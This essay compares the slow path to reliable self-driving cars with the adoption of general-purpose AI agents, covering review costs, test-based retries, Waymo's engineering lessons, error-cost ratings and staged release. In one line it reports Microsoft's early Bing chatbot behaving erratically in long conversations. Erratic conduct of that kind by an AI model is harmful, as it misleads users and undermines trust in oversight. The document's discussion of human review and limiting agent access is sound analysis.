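In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that people in ten US cities would be able to use self-driving ride services by July 2023, and made about a dozen similar bets. He lost, and in *Self-driving car bets* (2023) he concluded that there is a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough". But he thinks people who expect reliability to hold back AI in general are reading too much into one example. Driving depends on not making a mistake in a rare moment of danger, whereas software engineers can write tests and think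 before they act, rather than make a long series of snap judgements without checking their work.

The benefit of checking is easy to calculate. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, reviewing an agent's attempt takes r minutes, and the agent fails in a share f of cases. If the reviewer catches every failure and redoes the work,

human time per task = r + fT

A car that failed on 10% of trips would be useless as a robotaxi, but an agent that fails as often can still save time if its work is quick to check. If a person reviews the agent's work on an hour-long task in ten minutes and redoes the failures, they spend 16 minutes per task on average. If the review takes as long as the task itself, the average is 66 minutes, and the person would save time by working alone.

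Automatic tests can improve reliability even more. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and can retry until its work passes a perfect test, allowing up to three attempts raises its success rate to 99.9%. That adds two nines without improving the model. However, this calculation requires the attempts to be independent, and an agent that always fails on certain tasks gains nothing from retrying them. Many tasks also have no such test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, but preparing a legal filing involves strategy on which reasonable lawyers disagree.

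Human review can weaken as a model improves. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes Karpathy as saying that coding agents "really started to actually work" in December 2025, two months after his interview with Patel. Karpathy trusted them more and more, until he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. He was describing vibe coding, so this doesn't contradict his view of critical software. But a reviewer who has seen hundreds of good results may check the next one less carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people who must approve every action will often do so without properly checking.

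Speed also raises the standard agents must meet. Patel mentioned the common objection that self-driving cars had to meet an unusually high standard because human drivers make a mistake only about once in seven years. Karpathy replied that critical software could require an equally high standard. Seven years of full-time work is about 14,000 hours. If coding agents made one catastrophic mistake every 14,000 hours, a company running 1,000 of them at human speed would have one about every 14 hours.

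### What else slowed self-driving cars

Some causes of the delay had little to do with reliability. Every robotaxi is an expensive machine that needs maintenance, and Karpathy thought in 2025 that Waymo's service was still uneconomical. Its remote assistants add to the cost. The driving software must also run fast enough on a computer inside the car, which limits how large the software can be. A company can offer a language model to another customer without building anything for them, and Karpathy agreed with Patel that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical.

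Law and public opinion also affect how fast self-driving cars spread. Slotkin (2026) argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people's belief that they drive better than average is slowing the adoption of cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Christiano says the pandemic also set back ride services. If these causes account for much of the delay, the history of self-driving cars is weaker evidence about how long AI takes to become reliable.

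Slow institutions also hold back general-purpose AI, however. Brooks notes that Microsoft adopted the free operating system Linux only in 2012, two decades after its creation, though he thinks hardware spreads even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it was used in only an estimated 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures predate today's agents, but they show that many people can take up a tool quickly while most of their work stays the same.

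Patel offered another reason to expect faster progress. Self-driving companies spent years teaching cars to recognise objects and respond sensibly to unfamiliar scenes. Large models already have some of this general understanding, so taking one into a new field might be more like taking a working robotaxi to another city than starting again. Karpathy was not sure how much of this understanding language models get without extra work, because they still had many gaps. METR's current guidance on time horizons also gives a reason for doubt. It compares a model to a new hire or contractor without a regular employee's background knowledge, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

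If Patel's comparison holds, the later cities are the better guide, and Waymo entered those much faster than its first. In 2023, a reader asked Christiano for a new forecast, and his median was two and a half years until people could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo had public riders in ten metropolitan areas by February 2026, almost exactly on time, although Orlando is not one of the 50 largest cities and Waymo still admitted riders by invitation in some cities. Christiano had been too optimistic in 2016, but his 2023 forecast, made after the first city had opened, was nearly right.

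Christiano's experience with cars made him only slightly more cautious about AI. In 2023 he still gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that the outcome is the same even if Karpathy is right and the change takes ten years instead of two to five.

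### Waymo and the end-to-end companies

Self-driving companies disagree about whether better AI can remove the need for local work. In August 2026 Waymo published ten lessons from more than 200 million driverless miles, several of which concern what a car needs besides a good model. Cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar measures shapes, and radar tracks speed through rain and fog. Detailed maps free the car's computer to process anything new. A separate safety system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if the path is unsafe.

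The other lessons are about developing the software. Waymo has replaced many small models with a few large ones. It requires simulations where other traffic reacts to the car, because drivers in a replayed recording can't. An AI "Critic" looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation, and human experts help judge whether a new version is ready. Even so, Waymo says a system matures only through driving with nobody else responsible for the car.

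Waymo also uses a model that interprets images and language to help with unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals after a collision. This is the kind of general understanding Patel had in mind. But the model is too slow to control the car directly. Less than three months after publishing the lessons, Waymo filed its recall over intersections where police direct traffic.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Waymo's rivals Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The companies say these systems can reason like people. Tesla also relies on cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a "fool's errand", according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software,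 told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale.

Waabi (2026), which makes software for self-driving trucks, reports that a system trained on one make of truck drove another from the first mile without human intervention. The second truck had different sensors and controls, and Waabi says the system needed no new data, real or simulated. But Waabi gives no mileage or failure rate. Even if the truck had driven 1,000 miles without an intervention, the true rate could be as high as one every 333 miles, by the rule of three. Success in a new truck is also only indirect evidence of how the system would perform in a new city. Waabi says its system handles both highways and city streets, but gives no failure rates for either.

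Both sides have a commercial interest in their answer. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo, which has a head start. Its rivals benefit if investors believe these companies can enter new markets without years of local work. Waymo has published much stronger evidence of safety than its rivals, but its crash record covers the whole combination of sensors, maps, software and remote staff, so it can't show which of them are necessary. Thirumalai says the cars saw far better with all three kinds of sensor, but the ten lessons include no comparative figures. Waymo could publish results with each part removed, and its rivals could publish their driverless mileage along with full crash reports.

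The two sides' approaches overlap. In *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024), Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that Waymo also uses large end-to-end models, but that they are not enough. They can give "a great demo, like almost out of the box", but the hard problems lie in the last 0.0001%, or one case in a million. According to Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, he also believes that cars which need human supervision will never naturally evolve into robotaxis. AI assistants could have a similar problem, because a good record under supervision includes the supervisor's corrections.

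If the end-to-end companies are right, entering a new city will take less engineering. Someone will still have to measure how often the cars fail there, so the third premise would be weaker but not false.

### Which uses resemble driving

The parallel is strongest where an error does serious damage, is hard to catch in time and cannot be undone. The ratings below are rough judgements and would change with the details of each job.

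| Use of a general-purpose model | Cost of an error | Checking before it takes effect | Undoing it afterwards | Resemblance to driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting names for a product | Very low | Easy | Easy | Weak |
| Writing code that must pass thorough tests | Low to moderate | Mostly automatic | Usually easy | Weak |
| Booking travel or issuing refunds | Moderate | Possible, but slow | Sometimes, at a cost | Moderate |
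| Drafting a legal filing | High | Needs a lawyer's time | Hard once filed | Moderate |
| Changing a live database of personal records | High | Hard at full speed | Backups can restore deletions, but not undo a leak | Strong |
| Directing emergency care without a doctor | Very high | Little time | Often impossible | Strong |

The same model could do all six jobs, but general-purpose AI won't spread at the same speed in each. In the first two rows, it can be useful long before it is dependable. In the last two, Karpathy's march of nines is a reasonable guide, though some jobs could take even longer than self-driving cars have, since he points out that software covers a wider range of situations than driving.

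A company can also make a job less like driving. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making actions reversible and giving an agent access only to what its task requires. An agent that edits a copy of a database, and needs approval before the changes go live, has a much easier job than one that edits the original. Robotaxis have fewer such options. A car can stop in an unclear situation, but it can't undo a turn, and stopping can cause harm.

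### Release without a local trial

Waymo enters one city at a time and in stages, so a serious new fault can appear while few people are exposed to it. But developers usually release a general-purpose model to customers in every field at once. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples of obvious faults that developers missed before release. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers apparently had not expected, and Google seems never to have tested an image generator on historical figures.

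A developer can limit the harm by first releasing a model to a random 1% of users, but this is a poor substitute for a local trial because it provides only a little evidence about each of thousands of domains. A self-driving car company that enters one city at a time gets a lot of evidence about one domain. Suppose users send a general-purpose model 100 million requests a day, and one in 100,000 concerns a particular kind of contract. A 1% release would include only about ten of these requests a day. Even if someone checked all ten answers and found them good, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

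Regulators also have less control over where people use a general-purpose model. Narayanan and Kapoor say the threat of losing a licence restrained self-driving companies, and they think Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its permits. California could ban Waymo from freeways without stopping its service on city streets. Outside fields such as medicine, a general-purpose model rarely needs separate permission for each use. Cummings wants regulators to set operating limits for AI systems and issue permits based on those limits. This would create something like the city-by-city trial for the riskiest uses.

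Without such rules, each customer decides whether to run a trial. A bank could run an agent alongside its staff, compare their decisions, and then let the agent handle small reversible transactions before larger ones. This would slow adoption, much as Waymo's stages slow its entry into a city. But another bank could skip these steps and use the model for everything on the day of its release, so whether adoption is slow where errors are serious depends partly on how careful customers choose to be.
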